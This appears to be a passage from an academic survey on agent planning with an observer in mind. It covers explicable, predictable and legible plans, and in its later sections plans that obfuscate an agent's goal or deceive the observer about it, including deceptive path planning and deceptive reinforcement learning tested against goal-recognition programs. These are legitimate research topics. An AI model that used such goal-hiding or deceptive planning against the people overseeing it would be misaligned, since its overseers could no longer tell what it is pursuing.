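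Zhang and colleagues chose test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. Participants also had only one label, "building tower", so they were in effect judging whether each action helped to build the tower. Chakraborti and colleagues object more generally that someone who can say what an action is for may still not have expected it.

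Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, compare the agent's plan with the expected plans more directly. They write down the observer's model as a planning problem, let a planner generate the plans that are optimal in it, and measure how far the agent's plan is from the closest of these. They use three distances:

- The action distance is 1 minus the number of distinct actions that the plans share, divided by the number that appear in either.
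- The causal link distance does the same for links between actions, where one action produces something that the next one needs.
- The state sequence distance compares the situations that the two plans pass through, step by step.

A single distance can miss what bothers people. In one of their examples, a self-driving car changes lanes and only then turns on its indicator. This plan contains the same distinct actions as the normal one, so the action distance is zero. The state sequence distance is above zero because the indicator is off while the car changes lanes.

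Kulkarni and colleagues fit a regression model that uses the three distances to predict what fraction of a plan's actions people will call explicable. For the car, 20 licensed drivers labelled simulated plans and answered questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built the observer's model from the majority answers. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained 90% of the variation in the scores for the car and 75% for a delivery robot. Ridge regression, a linear method, explained only 54% and 31%, so a weighted sum of the distances doesn't fully capture how explicable people find a plan.

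The planner uses the predicted score to guide its search, but it can't stop at the first plan it finds, because each new action can raise or lower the score. For example, if a car parks perfectly and then switches on its indicator, that last action makes an otherwise explicable plan less explicable. The planner therefore searches all loop-free plans within a cost limit.

Ten people gave the resulting plans higher average scores than the cost-optimal plans on all 13 new driving problems. The explicable plan cost more in seven of the problems and the same in the other six, where the car could score higher at no extra cost. The delivery robot had less opportunity to do this, because its lowest-cost plan was often to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, while the explicable plan needed separate trips. Nine people gave the robot's explicable plans higher scores on eight new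 problems, but they may have been reporting what they wanted rather than what they expected. A later section discusses this confound.

### Explaining instead of conforming

The agent can also correct the observer's model. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) treat conforming to people's expectations and changing them through explanation as the two main uses of a model of the observer. They describe explanation as model reconciliation, in which the agent tells the observer how their models differ. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, the agent has to keep explaining until the observer agrees that its plan was the best one under the circumstances. On the grid, one sentence about the water would be enough, because the observer would then expect the detour and be surprised by anything else.

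If m is the cost of giving the explanation, measured in steps, the agent has three options:

| What the agent does | Cost to the agent | Distance from what the observer expects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks through the water | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Goes around and says nothing | 14 | 2 | 14 + 2α |
| Goes around and mentions the water | 14 + m | 0 | 14 + m |

Explaining is best if m is less than both 1 and 2α. If α is below 0.5 and m is above 2α, the agent should go around in silence, even though this looks odd. It should walk through the water only if the observer's surprise matters enough (α above 0.5) and m is greater than the one step that explaining would save.

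Kulkarni and colleagues give several reasons why m might be high. An explanation takes up the observer's attention, which is a problem in the middle of a critical mission or when the agent has to correct several beliefs at once. Sometimes the agent and the observer can't communicate at all. But the plan the observer expects may be impossible, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that the agent must then communicate.

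The case for explaining is also stronger when the agent repeats the trip. If it makes the trip ten times before the water dries, walking through the water takes ten extra steps in total, while one explanation may cover every trip. Conforming also leaves the observer believing that the floor is dry, a possible white lie that is discussed in later sections. Some planners include the explanation in the plan as an action, as described in the section on nested-belief goals.

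### Predictable plans

An observer may find nothing odd in a plan and still have no idea what comes next. If he has to work around the agent, this can matter more than whether the plan looks sensible. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers all the rest. With the same noisily rational observer as before, this is

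P(rest | first t actions) = exp(−β c(rest)) / Σ exp(−β c(r))

where c is cost and the sum runs over every way r of finishing the task in the time left. If t is zero, the observer has to guess the whole plan in advance, and the most predictable plan is simply the cheapest.

Suppose the grid has no water, and the observer knows that the goal is A and that the agent has 12 steps to get there. Every way of finishing on time then has the same cost, so the probability does not depend on β and equals one divided by the number of shortest completions.

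| First four steps | Position | Shortest completions | Probability of inferring the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 left | (0,0) | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 left, 1 up | (1,1) | 8 | 0.125 |
| 2 left, 2 up | (2,2) | 28 | 0.036 |
| 1 left, 3 up | (3,3) | 56 | 0.018 |
| 4 up | (4,4) | 70 | 0.014 |

All of these openings belong to shortest routes, so they are equally explicable. If the agent starts with four steps left, the only shortest route remaining is straight up. If it starts with four steps up, the observer knows where it is going, but 70 shortest routes remain. An explicable plan can therefore be very unpredictable.

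The reverse is also possible. The agent could walk four cells left, turn back for one step, return to (0,0) and then go up. Once it is back in the corner, only one shortest completion remains, so the rest is easy to predict. But the whole plan is two steps longer than necessary, and the observer cannot explain the turn.

The left-first route is both predictable and legible, but a route can also have one property without the other. Suppose an agent walks straight up to (4,8). If the observer knows that it wants A, he can predict the rest of its route, because only one shortest path remains. If he thinks A and B are equally likely, he can't tell whether it will go left or right, and his probability of guessing the rest correctly falls from 1 to 0.5.

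Fisac and colleagues developed their method for tasks in which a robot must visit several targets in any order. In one example, the shortest tour of five targets starts at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three remains unclear. A robot that starts at target 1 travels farther, but people can see that it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5. The planner chooses the beginning and ending of the plan together, so that the ending is easy to communicate and the beginning communicates it. Because the number of possible endings grows quickly, the planner adds up only the ones that require the least travel. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut gave the same plan as the full calculation 242 times for t = 1 and 263 times for t = 2.

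In an online experiment with 200 people, each participant saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the rest. The calculated probabilities correlated at 0.87 with how often people were right. People who saw no visits did best with the shortest tour, and people who saw one did best with the plan designed for one. People who saw two did clearly better with the plan designed for two than with the shortest tour, but not clearly better than with the plan designed for one. The advantage may be smaller in general, because Fisac and colleagues selected layouts in which they expected the method to produce a large gain.

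Participants didn't always like the robot they could predict best. Some who saw two targets complained about the strange starts of the robot that planned for observers who see two, and one participant who saw fewer said that robot "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". Fisac and colleagues suggest combining predictability for several values of t, which would limit how odd the start can be.

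They also tested the method in person with 14 people and a more balanced choice of layouts. An autonomous robot visited five targets, and participants tried to steer a small robot to the last three in time to switch off their alarms. They succeeded more often when the autonomous robot planned its tour to be predictable after one target than when it took the shortest tour (p < 0.001), and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it.

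### When none of the expected goals fits

The formulas for legibility include only the candidate goals, so an observer who sees something absurd still has to divide all his belief among them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, add an unknown-model hypothesis, under which none of the observer's explicit models of the agent is right. They represent it as an agent that behaves at random, so that every possible behaviour has the same small likelihood, and they give it a lower prior than the explicit models.

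The explicability of what the observer has seen so far is then the total probability he gives to the explicit models, which is one minus the probability of the unknown model. If he has only one explicit model and judges whole plans by their cost, explicability ranks them in the same order as the cost distance does. With several models, only their total probability matters, so the observer isn't surprised merely because he can't tell which of two ordinary goals the agent has.

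Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot that can move down, left and right but can't enter the same cell twice. Its manager thinks that it is fetching either coffee or mail, though he knows that it might have some other task. In fact it is fetching coffee. The paper compares four ways it could begin:

| Beginning | What the manager can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | It fits an efficient plan for coffee and one for mail, so it is explicable but not legible. |
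| P2 | It fits only an efficient plan for coffee, so it is both explicable and legible. |
| P3 | It is inefficient for either goal, but the robot will almost certainly continue down the corridor, so it is predictable. |
| P4 | It is a long detour after which the robot can no longer reach the mail. |

Earlier definitions of legibility would favour P4 because it rules out the mail completely. But P4 is a very poor way to get coffee, so the manager may reasonably conclude that the robot is doing something else. Once the unknown model has a prior above zero, P2 becomes more legible than P4.

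The same thing happens on the grid if the agent overshoots column 0. Suppose A and B have priors of 0.45 each, the unknown model has a prior of 0.10, and β is still 0.25. For A and B, the relative likelihood of a route is again exp(−β × excess cost), where the excess cost is the number of steps the route adds to the shortest plan. Under the unknown model, every route has a relative likelihood of 0.05, about the same as a route with 12 extra steps has under A or B.

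If the agent goes directly to (0,0), its excess cost is 0 for A and 8 for B. The weights are 0.45 × 1 = 0.450 for A, 0.45 × 0.135 = 0.061 for B and 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 for the unknown model, so P(A) = 0.450 / 0.516 = 0.87. If it continues to (−3,0), it has to come back three cells, and the excess costs rise to 6 and 14. The weights of A and B fall to 0.100 and 0.014 while the unknown model's stays at 0.005, so P(A) drops to 0.84.

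| Route so far | Excess cost for A | P(A) | P(unknown model) | P(A) without the unknown model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly to (0,0) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| On to (−3,0) | 6 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| To (0,0), then eight steps of pacing that end there | 8 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| On to (−10,0) | 20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Without the unknown model, wasted steps cancel out as before, so P(A) is the same in every row. Including it stops them from cancelling, because waste is no surprise under that model. This gives a reason for the limit on exaggeration that Dragan and Srinivasa had to impose from outside. How soon the limit takes effect depends on β. The observer here expects a rather careless agent, so he forgives a small overshoot. With β = 1, going on to (−3,0) would lower P(A) from 0.99 to 0.18.

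Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible, which follows from the definitions. Explicability is the total probability of all the explicit models, and legibility counts only those with the true goal, so legibility can never exceed explicability. An illegible plan can still be explicable, however. For example, walking up the middle of the grid is perfectly explicable but leaves P(A) at about 0.50.

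*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, tested some of these claims on people recruited online. One prediction was that a detour of a given length looks more surprising when the robot has passed up more good alternatives. (The grid calculation leaves this out because it compares a route only with the best one.) Twenty-two people rated the same detour on two maps, and their average surprise was 8.2 out of 10 on the map with more alternatives and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference fits the prediction, but it is small, and the analysis excluded 12 other people who had failed a check on what they expected the robot to do.

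Another test compared a path that could lead to coffee or mail with one that could lead only to coffee. Average surprise was similar, at 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.4). This fits the claim that uncertainty between familiar goals isn't surprising, but a test with about 30 people per group could easily miss a modest difference.

The clearest result came from a test of whether inexplicable plans are illegible. One group saw a robot take a roundabout path that ruled out the mail as its goal, which should have been strong evidence for the coffee under the older definition. But 27 of the 30 people said its goal was neither. In the group that saw a direct path to the coffee, 28 of 31 named the right goal. The instructions had mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the maps also showed a plant and a trash bin. People without these hints might hold on to the listed goals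 for longer.

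## Obfuscating plans: keeping several goals possible

The plans described so far help an observer understand the agent, but an agent can also plan to keep the observer uncertain. Suppose a port crew has to load a sensitive crate onto a ship and take in some new cargo. An outsider knows what the port has in stock. His informants tell him when a crate goes aboard or new cargo arrives, but not which crates these are. He can work out which crate went aboard from what he knows about the remaining stock if the crew loads the ship first, but not if the new cargo arrives first. Both plans take the same amount of work and have the same result for the port.

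*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) uses this example to introduce a kind of planning in which the agent controls what the observer can rule out. The observer only keeps track of what is possible, without calculating probabilities.

### What the observer can't rule out

A controlled-observability planning problem consists of the agent's world (its facts, actions and initial state), a set of n candidate goals that includes the true one, and an observation model. The observation model gives the signal O(a, s′) that the observer receives when action a leads to state s′. The observer knows all of this except which goal is true, and draws conclusions after the agent has finished.

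The observer's belief is the set of all states that fit the signals so far. When a new signal o arrives, he updates his belief b to

b′ = { s′ : some action a leads from a state in b to s′, and O(a, s′) = o }

A plan is k-ambiguous if it achieves the true goal and at least k of the candidate goals hold in some state of the final belief. It is j-legible if it achieves the true goal and at most j of them do. Both k and j lie between 1 and n.

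Suppose the agent on the two-goal grid is going to A and the observer knows where it starts. The table shows which goals remain possible at the end under each of three sensors.

| What the observer sees after each step | Four left, then eight up | Eight up, then four left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the row | A and B | A and B |
| Only the column | A | A |
| The exact cell in rows 0 to 6, only "out of sight" above | A | A and B |

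With the row sensor, every route to A has a mirror image that leads to B and produces the same signals, so any route the agent takes leaves both goals possible. With the column sensor, the last signal is column 0, which rules out B. The agent has a choice only with the third sensor. If it disappears from view at (4,6) and then takes six more steps, it could have reached either corner, but if it disappears at (0,6) and takes two more steps, it can't have reached B.

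This observer considers every plan that fits the signals, however wasteful, so the agent doesn't have to guess his β. But a goal that remains possible may still be unlikely. An observer who thought goal A nine times as likely as goal B before the agent set out may still think so after a 2-ambiguous plan.

### When the observer knows the goal

Hiding the goal and hiding the plan are different tasks. Suppose the observer with the row sensor, which had completely hidden the goal, learns that the agent was going to A. He knows when the agent moved up, and the four remaining steps must all have been to the left, so he can reconstruct the whole route.

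Kulkarni and colleagues therefore define two more kinds of plan for an observer who knows the goal. Both depend on the set of plans that fit the signals, and every plan in this set must achieve the goal. A plan is ℓ-diverse if the set contains at least ℓ plans and each pair is at least a distance d apart, which hides the agent's actions. A plan is m-similar if the set contains at least m plans and no two are more than d apart, which gives the observer a good idea of the agent's actions.

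With the third sensor, an agent that goes up the middle takes its last five steps out of sight. One of those steps must be up, so five routes fit the signals. By the action distance from the previous section, the closest two routes are 0.29 apart and the farthest two are 0.59 apart. The plan is therefore 5-diverse when d = 0.25, and when d = 0.5 it isn't m-similar for any m.

The definition of m-similar plans requires m to be at least 2, so it excludes a plan that the observer can reconstruct exactly, even though such a plan is as clear as possible.

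### One search for hiding and showing

Kulkarni and colleagues use the same search for all four kinds of plan:

1. The search starts with the agent's true initial state and the observer's initial belief.
2. It takes the most promising entry from its list and applies a goal test. If the entry passes, the search returns the plan that led to it.
3. Otherwise, it tries every action the agent could take next, works out the signal that each would send, and updates the belief.
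4. A heuristic estimates how far each new entry is from a solution. The search adds the entries to the list and goes back to step 2.

For a k-ambiguous plan, the search picks k − 1 decoys, which are false goals that should remain possible to the observer. The goal test checks that the agent has reached its own goal and that each decoy holds in at least one state in the observer's belief. The heuristic adds the estimated distances from the agent's state to its goal and from the belief to the farthest decoy. If no plan works with these decoys, the search tries others, and as a last resort it lowers k.

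Kulkarni and colleagues adapt the method from hiding information to revealing it by changing only the goal test and the heuristic. The test checks that at most j goals remain possible. The heuristic still rewards progress toward the true goal and toward j − 1 others that may remain possible, but it subtracts the distance to the n − j goals that must be ruled out, so the search moves away from them. For ℓ-diverse plans, the heuristic subtracts the smallest distance between the plans that fit the signals, and for m-similar plans, it adds the largest distance.

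At first, the search treats two entries as duplicates if the agent's true state is the same in both. This saves time but can discard the right plan. With the third sensor, the search might reach A by the left side, find that B is impossible, and then discard the route up the middle because it ends in the same cell. If the search runs out of entries, it also compares one other state from each belief, then two, and so on. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, it will eventually find a plan if there is one.

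In an earlier version of the paper, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) give an example with four blocks. B is on C, C is on A, A is on D, and D is on the table. The observer knows this starting arrangement, but then learns only whether each action takes a block from the table or from another block, and whether it puts one on the table or on another block. The robot wants A on B, and the decoy goals are B on C and D on C.

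The shortest plan takes six actions to put B and C on the table and A on B, and it lets the observer rule out both decoys. The planner's 3-ambiguous plan takes six more actions and ends by moving C from the table onto D. As far as the observer can tell, the robot could instead have put D on C, or put A back on D earlier and then B on C.

Four of the six extra actions only lift a block and put it down again. The last two would have been enough to keep all three goals possible. The legible plan in this example, which must leave no more than two goals possible, takes eight actions, although the shortest plan already leaves only the true goal possible. This is probably because the heuristic also rewards progress toward the other permitted goal. The method finds plans that pass the test, but not necessarily the shortest ones.

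### How hard the problem is

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. The memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and no method can avoid this in every case. Ordinary planning without an observer needs much less memory because it only has to track one state at a time. An observer's belief is a set of states. A world with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so writing down a single belief can take about a million bits, and there are 2 to the power of about a million possible beliefs.

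The proof uses an observer who receives no signals and doesn't know the initial state. To make the observer certain that a goal holds, the agent needs a plan that achieves the goal from every possible initial state. Earlier work had shown that finding such a plan is EXPSPACE-complete.

This result is about the worst case, but small problems are manageable. In the 2019 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues generated 50 problems in each of three standard domains, with five candidate goals per problem. The observer learned only the type of each action, such as "load truck". The table shows the average plan length and, in brackets, the average computing time in seconds.

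| Domain | Optimal plan | 3-ambiguous | 2-legible | 3-diverse | 3-similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 9.6 (1) | 12.3 (197) | 12.4 (214) | 10.8 (141) | 11.3 (101) |
| Logistics | 23.7 (8) | 28.6 (206) | 27.3 (248) | 25.9 (100) | 27.9 (45) |
| Driverlog | 11.2 (2) | 14.3 (145) | 13.5 (186) | 13.6 (112) | 13.0 (59) |

Hiding the goal among three made the plans 21% to 28% longer, and showing it made them 15% to 29% longer. Some of this extra length may come from the search rather than the task, as in the blocks example. The computing times are more discouraging, especially because the averages leave out 25 of the 150 problems, where the goal-hiding or goal-showing search reached its 20-minute limit. Most of the solved problems needed only the first, fast round of the search.

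The agent can also influence what the observer sees. The 2018 version includes a demonstration in which a robot adds sugar to a cup. To hide the ingredient, it asks the person watching to stir something, and while he is distracted it picks up an unlabelled container. To show the ingredient, it asks him to pass the container labelled "sugar". (An agent may also need to inform one observer while keeping another in the dark, which is the subject of a later section.)

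### How long the goal can stay hidden

An agent may need to hide its goal for only part of the way. In *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016) measure how long it can do so using worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps the agent can take without revealing its goal. Their observer assumes that the agent's plan is optimal or exceeds the optimal cost by no more than a known amount, and can therefore rule out goals that Kulkarni and colleagues' observer could not.

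If the observer sees every step on the two-goal grid, the worst-case distinctiveness is 8. The agent can climb the middle column to (4,8) because this path begins a shortest route to each goal, but its next step reveals which goal it is pursuing. If the observer sees only the row, the worst-case distinctiveness is 12, the length of the whole plan.

Keren and colleagues calculate this number by having an ordinary planner plan for two imaginary agents at once, one for each goal. After every action, an agent must declare the signal it produced. The agents get a small discount each time they declare the same signal together, but once either declares a signal alone, they get no more discounts. All the discounts together are worth less than one extra step. The planner therefore keeps both plans optimal and, among optimal plans, chooses those that look the same for longest.

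The same action can also produce different signals on different occasions. The calculation then assumes the signals that hide the goal longest, so its result is the longest the agent could hide its goal. An unlucky agent may reveal it much sooner.

Keren and colleagues prove that a more precise sensor never increases worst-case distinctiveness. A person can therefore compare this measure with the phone's GPS on and off, and decide whether the extra privacy is worth poorer navigation. The gain in privacy depends on what the sensor leaves out. In their logistics problems, worst-case distinctiveness averaged 1 step under full observation. It averaged 1.2 steps when the observer learned which truck, plane or package was involved in an action but not the type of action, and 13 when he learned the type but not the object. In both cases, he could not see trucks being loaded or unloaded. On grids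 of 25 by 25 cells, a sensor that couldn't distinguish the cells within groups of four raised the average only from 2.8 to 3.1.

### Private plans and secure plans

Suppose the observer on the grid sees only the row but has a copy of the agent's planner. The planner always moves the agent sideways and then up to reach goal A, and up and then sideways to reach goal B. The signals from either plan fit both goals, so both plans are private. But the observer can run the planner once for each goal and identify the agent's goal by checking which run produces the signals he received.

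A secure plan prevents this, because the planner would have produced the same signals whichever of the goals was real. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a secure plan is always private, but a private plan need not be secure. They classify Keren and colleagues' method as private but not secure. The 2018 version of Kulkarni and colleagues' method had the same weakness, and they suggested adding random noise to the heuristic.

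The 2019 version solves this more systematically. The agent picks a set of k goals that includes its own, draws one of them at random, and runs the planner as if the drawn goal were real. It keeps the resulting signals and discards the plan. Since the signals fit all k goals, the agent can then look for a plan that produces the same signals but achieves its true goal. If an agent on the grid wants A and draws B, the planner might return a plan that goes up and then right, and the agent would instead go up and then left. An observer who reruns the planner can discover that the agent drew B, but can't infer from this where the agent went.

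Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that even an observer with unlimited computing power can identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k, if the observer initially considered the k goals equally likely. Security only keeps the signals from adding to what the observer already knew. Security also requires extra work to find a correct plan for the true goal, and with this work the average computing time rose by 60% in Blocksworld and by just under 30% in the other two domains.

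Repeated trips to the same goal can also reveal it if the agent picks new decoys each time, because only the true goal is certain to be in every set. With five candidate goals and k = 3, two sets share only one decoy on average. An observer who can identify the sets will soon find the true goal, so the agent should keep the same decoys. Bernardini (2020) makes a related criticism of Keren and colleagues' strategy, which is optimal for a single run but not when the observer can learn the strategy from several.

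### Keeping the probabilities even

An observer who calculates probabilities may be almost sure of the goal even though others remain possible. To measure how uncertain he is, we can use the entropy of his belief:

H = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

With two goals, the entropy is 1 bit when both have a probability of 0.5, and zero when the observer is certain. On the grid with full observation, β = 0.25 and equal priors, the entropy falls to 0.53 after four steps to the left and stays there. If the agent goes up first, the entropy stays at 1 for eight steps and then falls to 0.53. Over the 12 steps, the entropy averages 0.60 for the left-first route, which is the most legible of the shortest routes, and 0.92 for the up-first route, which therefore hides the goal better.

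Steady progress toward a goal tends to reveal it. Guralnik (2026) points out that in continuous space, a controller that reliably moves the agent toward its target also concentrates the observer's belief on that target. Guralnik therefore treats the agent's position and the observer's belief as things to control together.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, apply entropy to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to behave. The reward function defines what the agent is after, so the observer has to choose between several candidate reward functions instead of goals. For each candidate r, the agent has already learned a Q-function. Q_r(s, a) is the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best to earn r. The observer's probabilities follow from how much reward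 the agent appears to have given up:

P(r | O) ∝ P(r) · exp( Σ [Q_r(s, a) − max Q_r(s, a′)] )

The sum is over all observed actions, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the same state. If every step has a reward of −1 and the agent doesn't discount future rewards, the sum is minus the number of wasted steps. The formula is then the same as the posterior in the first section with β = 1.

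At each step, the agent considers only actions that don't take it farther from its real reward, and chooses the one that leaves the observer's entropy highest. On the two-goal grid, this rule produces the up-first route. With more goals, the agent can zigzag between them, so Liu and colleagues drop a false candidate from the calculation when an action would take the agent away from it.

They also tested an "irrational" agent, which balances progress toward its real reward against behavior that makes little sense for any candidate reward. Both methods hide the real goal (dissimulation) without deliberately pointing to a false one (simulation).

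Both methods worked modestly against a goal-recognition program that didn't expect deception. Liu and colleagues subtracted the probability of the real destination from that of the most likely false one and averaged the difference over each path. The result was −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the entropy agent (p = 0.04) and −0.13 for a mildly irrational agent (p = 0.009). A more strongly irrational agent reached −0.009, so the two probabilities were nearly equal on average, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The entropy agent's paths were shorter than those of either irrational agent.

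Liu and colleagues then showed path-planning maps to 69 people recruited online and told them that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each person judged 38 randomly chosen scenes, in which the agent had completed 25%, 50% or 75% of its path. At 25%, participants' accuracy was close to chance. Overall, the deceptive agents' destinations were harder to identify than the honest agent's, especially when there were five possible destinations rather than three. But with three destinations and 75% of the path visible, participants identified the entropy agent's destination more often than the honest agent's, a difference of less than 3% that Liu and colleagues attribute to noise.

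They report no significance tests for the human results, so the evidence that the methods deceive people is weaker than the evidence that they deceive a program. People were also less accurate than the program when the agent was honest. Early in the path, people tended to favour a false destination over the honest agent's real one, presumably because they had been warned and mistook its direct route for a trick.

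## Deceptive plans and deceptive path planning

An obfuscating plan keeps the observer from settling on the agent's goal, while a deceptive plan can lead him to settle on the wrong one. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy escorting an important passenger to one of five destinations, while an observer waits to find out where to send an assassin. If the route leaves the destinations equally likely, the observer has to guess and may guess correctly, but if it makes a false destination look most likely, he sends the assassin to the wrong place.

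### Hiding the real goal and showing a false one

Barton Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell, who wrote about deception in strategy and intelligence, divided it into dissimulation, which hides what is real, and simulation, which shows something false. Masters and Sardina define both in terms of the observer's probabilities. Dissimulation occurs at a step if the real goal looks no likelier than some other goal, and simulation occurs if a false goal looks strictly likelier than the real one. Simulation therefore always involves dissimulation, but an agent can dissimulate without simulating. Later papers often use the terms "ambiguity" and "exaggeration" for roughly the same strategies as dissimulation and simulation, respectively.

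A step is truthful if the real goal looks more likely than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. Deception is a stricter condition than k-ambiguity because a false goal must look at least as likely as the real one, not merely possible.

On the two-goal grid, the agent's real goal is A, and the observer starts with equal priors. The observer favours A when the agent is left of column 4 and B when the agent is right of it. Every step in columns 0 to 3 is therefore truthful, and every step in columns 4 to 8 is deceptive.

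Masters and Sardina measure the deception in a path in three ways:

- Magnitude describes a single step. For simulation, it is the probability of the likeliest false goal minus that of the real goal. For dissimulation, it is the entropy of the observer's belief.
- Density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps in the path.
- Extent is how far the agent gets before the deception ends for good.

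They measure extent by finding the last deceptive point, which is the last position on the path where the step is deceptive. Such a point always exists if the observer sees every step and begins with equal priors, because the possible goals are tied at the start of the path and the agent stops at its real goal at the end.

Counting the steps up to the last deceptive point would be misleading, because an agent could circle a false goal indefinitely. One path might deceive the observer for 312 steps with 200 still to go, while another deceives for 203 with only 10 to go. The second path brings the agent much closer to its goal before the observer catches on. Masters and Sardina therefore use path completion, d(s, A) − d(n, A) for an agent at position n, which measures how much of the necessary distance the agent has covered, regardless of detours.

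### Where the deception has to end

No path can deceive this observer all the way to the real goal on the two-goal grid. We can work out where the deception must end from the distances alone. With equal priors, a step to n is deceptive if the agent has come at least as much closer to B as to A:

d(s, B) − d(n, B) ≥ d(s, A) − d(n, A)

Let r be the distance from n to A. The distance from n to B must be at least d(A, B) − r, since otherwise going from A to B through n would be shorter than the shortest path. (This assumes that a path costs the same in both directions.) Putting this into the inequality gives

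r ≥ ½ [d(A, B) + d(s, A) − d(s, B)]

Any step closer to A than this distance is truthful. With several false goals, the smallest resulting distance applies. Masters and Sardina call the distance at which deception becomes possible the radius of maximum probability. The formula gives a lower bound for this radius, because a map may have no deceptive position at exactly that distance.

On the grid, the radius is ½ (8 + 12 − 12) = 4. The only deceptive cell at this distance is (4,8), halfway between the goals, so it is the best possible last deceptive point, with a path completion of 12 − 4 = 8.

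The radius depends heavily on where the agent starts. If it started at (0,0), directly below A, the radius would be 0, because A would lie on a shortest route to B and the observer would stay undecided even when the agent reached A. If it started at (8,0), directly below B, the radius would be 8, so the agent would reveal its goal as soon as it was closer to A than B is. So a false goal hides the agent's intent better if it lies beyond the real goal than if the agent has to pass it on the way.

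The formula doesn't contain β, so the planner doesn't have to know how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. But if the priors P(A) and P(B) are unequal, the bracket gains the term ln(P(A)/P(B)) / β. For example, if the observer initially thinks B is three times as likely as A and β = 0.25, the radius shrinks from 4 to 1.8.

### Three deceptive routes compared

The agent can go straight up to (4,8) and then left. It can also step right first, go up column 5 and then turn left, or go all the way to B before turning back, in which case we assume it goes right to column 8 before going up. The table compares these routes with the legible one, which goes left first.

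| Route | Steps | Truthful steps | Steps at which B looks likelier | Highest P(B) | Entropy at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, then up | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Up the middle, then left | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Up column 5, then left | 14 | 4 | 9 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Through B | 20 | 4 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

All three deceptive routes have the same last deceptive point, (4,8), and the same density, ¼. By these measures, the agent gains nothing from a detour. The route up the middle is a shortest route, so an agent can deceive without taking a longer one.

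The routes differ in the magnitude of their deception. If the agent goes up the middle, the observer has no reason to prefer either goal, and if he had to send someone to one of the doors, he would be right half the time. Going up column 5 takes two extra steps, which is enough to make him choose the wrong door. Going through B makes him more confident in his mistake but takes another six steps. Whether those six steps are worth taking depends on what he does with his belief. If he just acts on the most likely goal, column 5 deceives him equally well.

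An agent can't maximise both kinds of magnitude at once, because the entropy falls as the simulation gets stronger.

### Four strategies for finding a route

Masters and Sardina propose four strategies. One takes a shortest path to a false goal and then continues to the real goal. The other three aim for a target, which is a deceptive position near the edge of the radius on a shortest path between the real goal and the false one. On the grid, the target is (4,8).

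The simplest of these takes a shortest path to the target and then to the real goal. This works on the open grid because the only shortest path to (4,8) runs up column 4. But if a pillar blocks (4,4), the agent must walk around it, and passing it in column 3 is as short as passing it in column 5. In column 3, the agent takes at least three truthful steps, and the observer leans toward A before returning to a tie. Masters and Sardina call such a path weakly deceptive because it includes truthful steps before its last deceptive point, whereas a strongly deceptive path has none.

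Another strategy penalizes positions that are closer to the real goal than to the false one during the search. The agent would then pass the pillar in column 5. However, the penalty only biases the search, and it is based on the current distances to the two goals, while the observer compares how much those distances have changed since the start. The two comparisons can disagree if the goals were not equally far away at the start.

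The last strategy removes all truthful positions from the search until the agent reaches the target. It therefore finds the shortest path through the target that is deceptive up to that point.

Masters and Sardina tested the strategies on 50 problems from two video-game maps, adding three goals at random places in each problem. They cut each path off at the radius and checked whether it was deceptive at six points before the cutoff. The table shows three of these points.

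| Strategy | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% | At 50% | At 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Through the false goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Through the target | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Through the target, adjusted search | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Through the target, truthful positions removed | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going through the false goal and removing truthful positions both deceived the observer at all six points, but the first made the path 74% longer than the shortest one and the second only 15% longer. When the agent was already going through the target, removing truthful positions added little more than 1% to the path's length. The adjusted search did no better overall than the simple one.

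Removing truthful positions took about 700 times as long as the simple strategy because the program calculated the probabilities during the search. The probabilities depend only on the start and the current position, so a planner that reuses the same map could calculate them once in advance.

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the strategy removes exactly those positions at which a goal-recognition program of this kind would favour the real goal, and Masters and Sardina tested it with such a program. They point out that a person would recognise the detour as a deception as soon as the agent reached the false goal and kept walking, while the program would not favour the real goal until the agent reached it.

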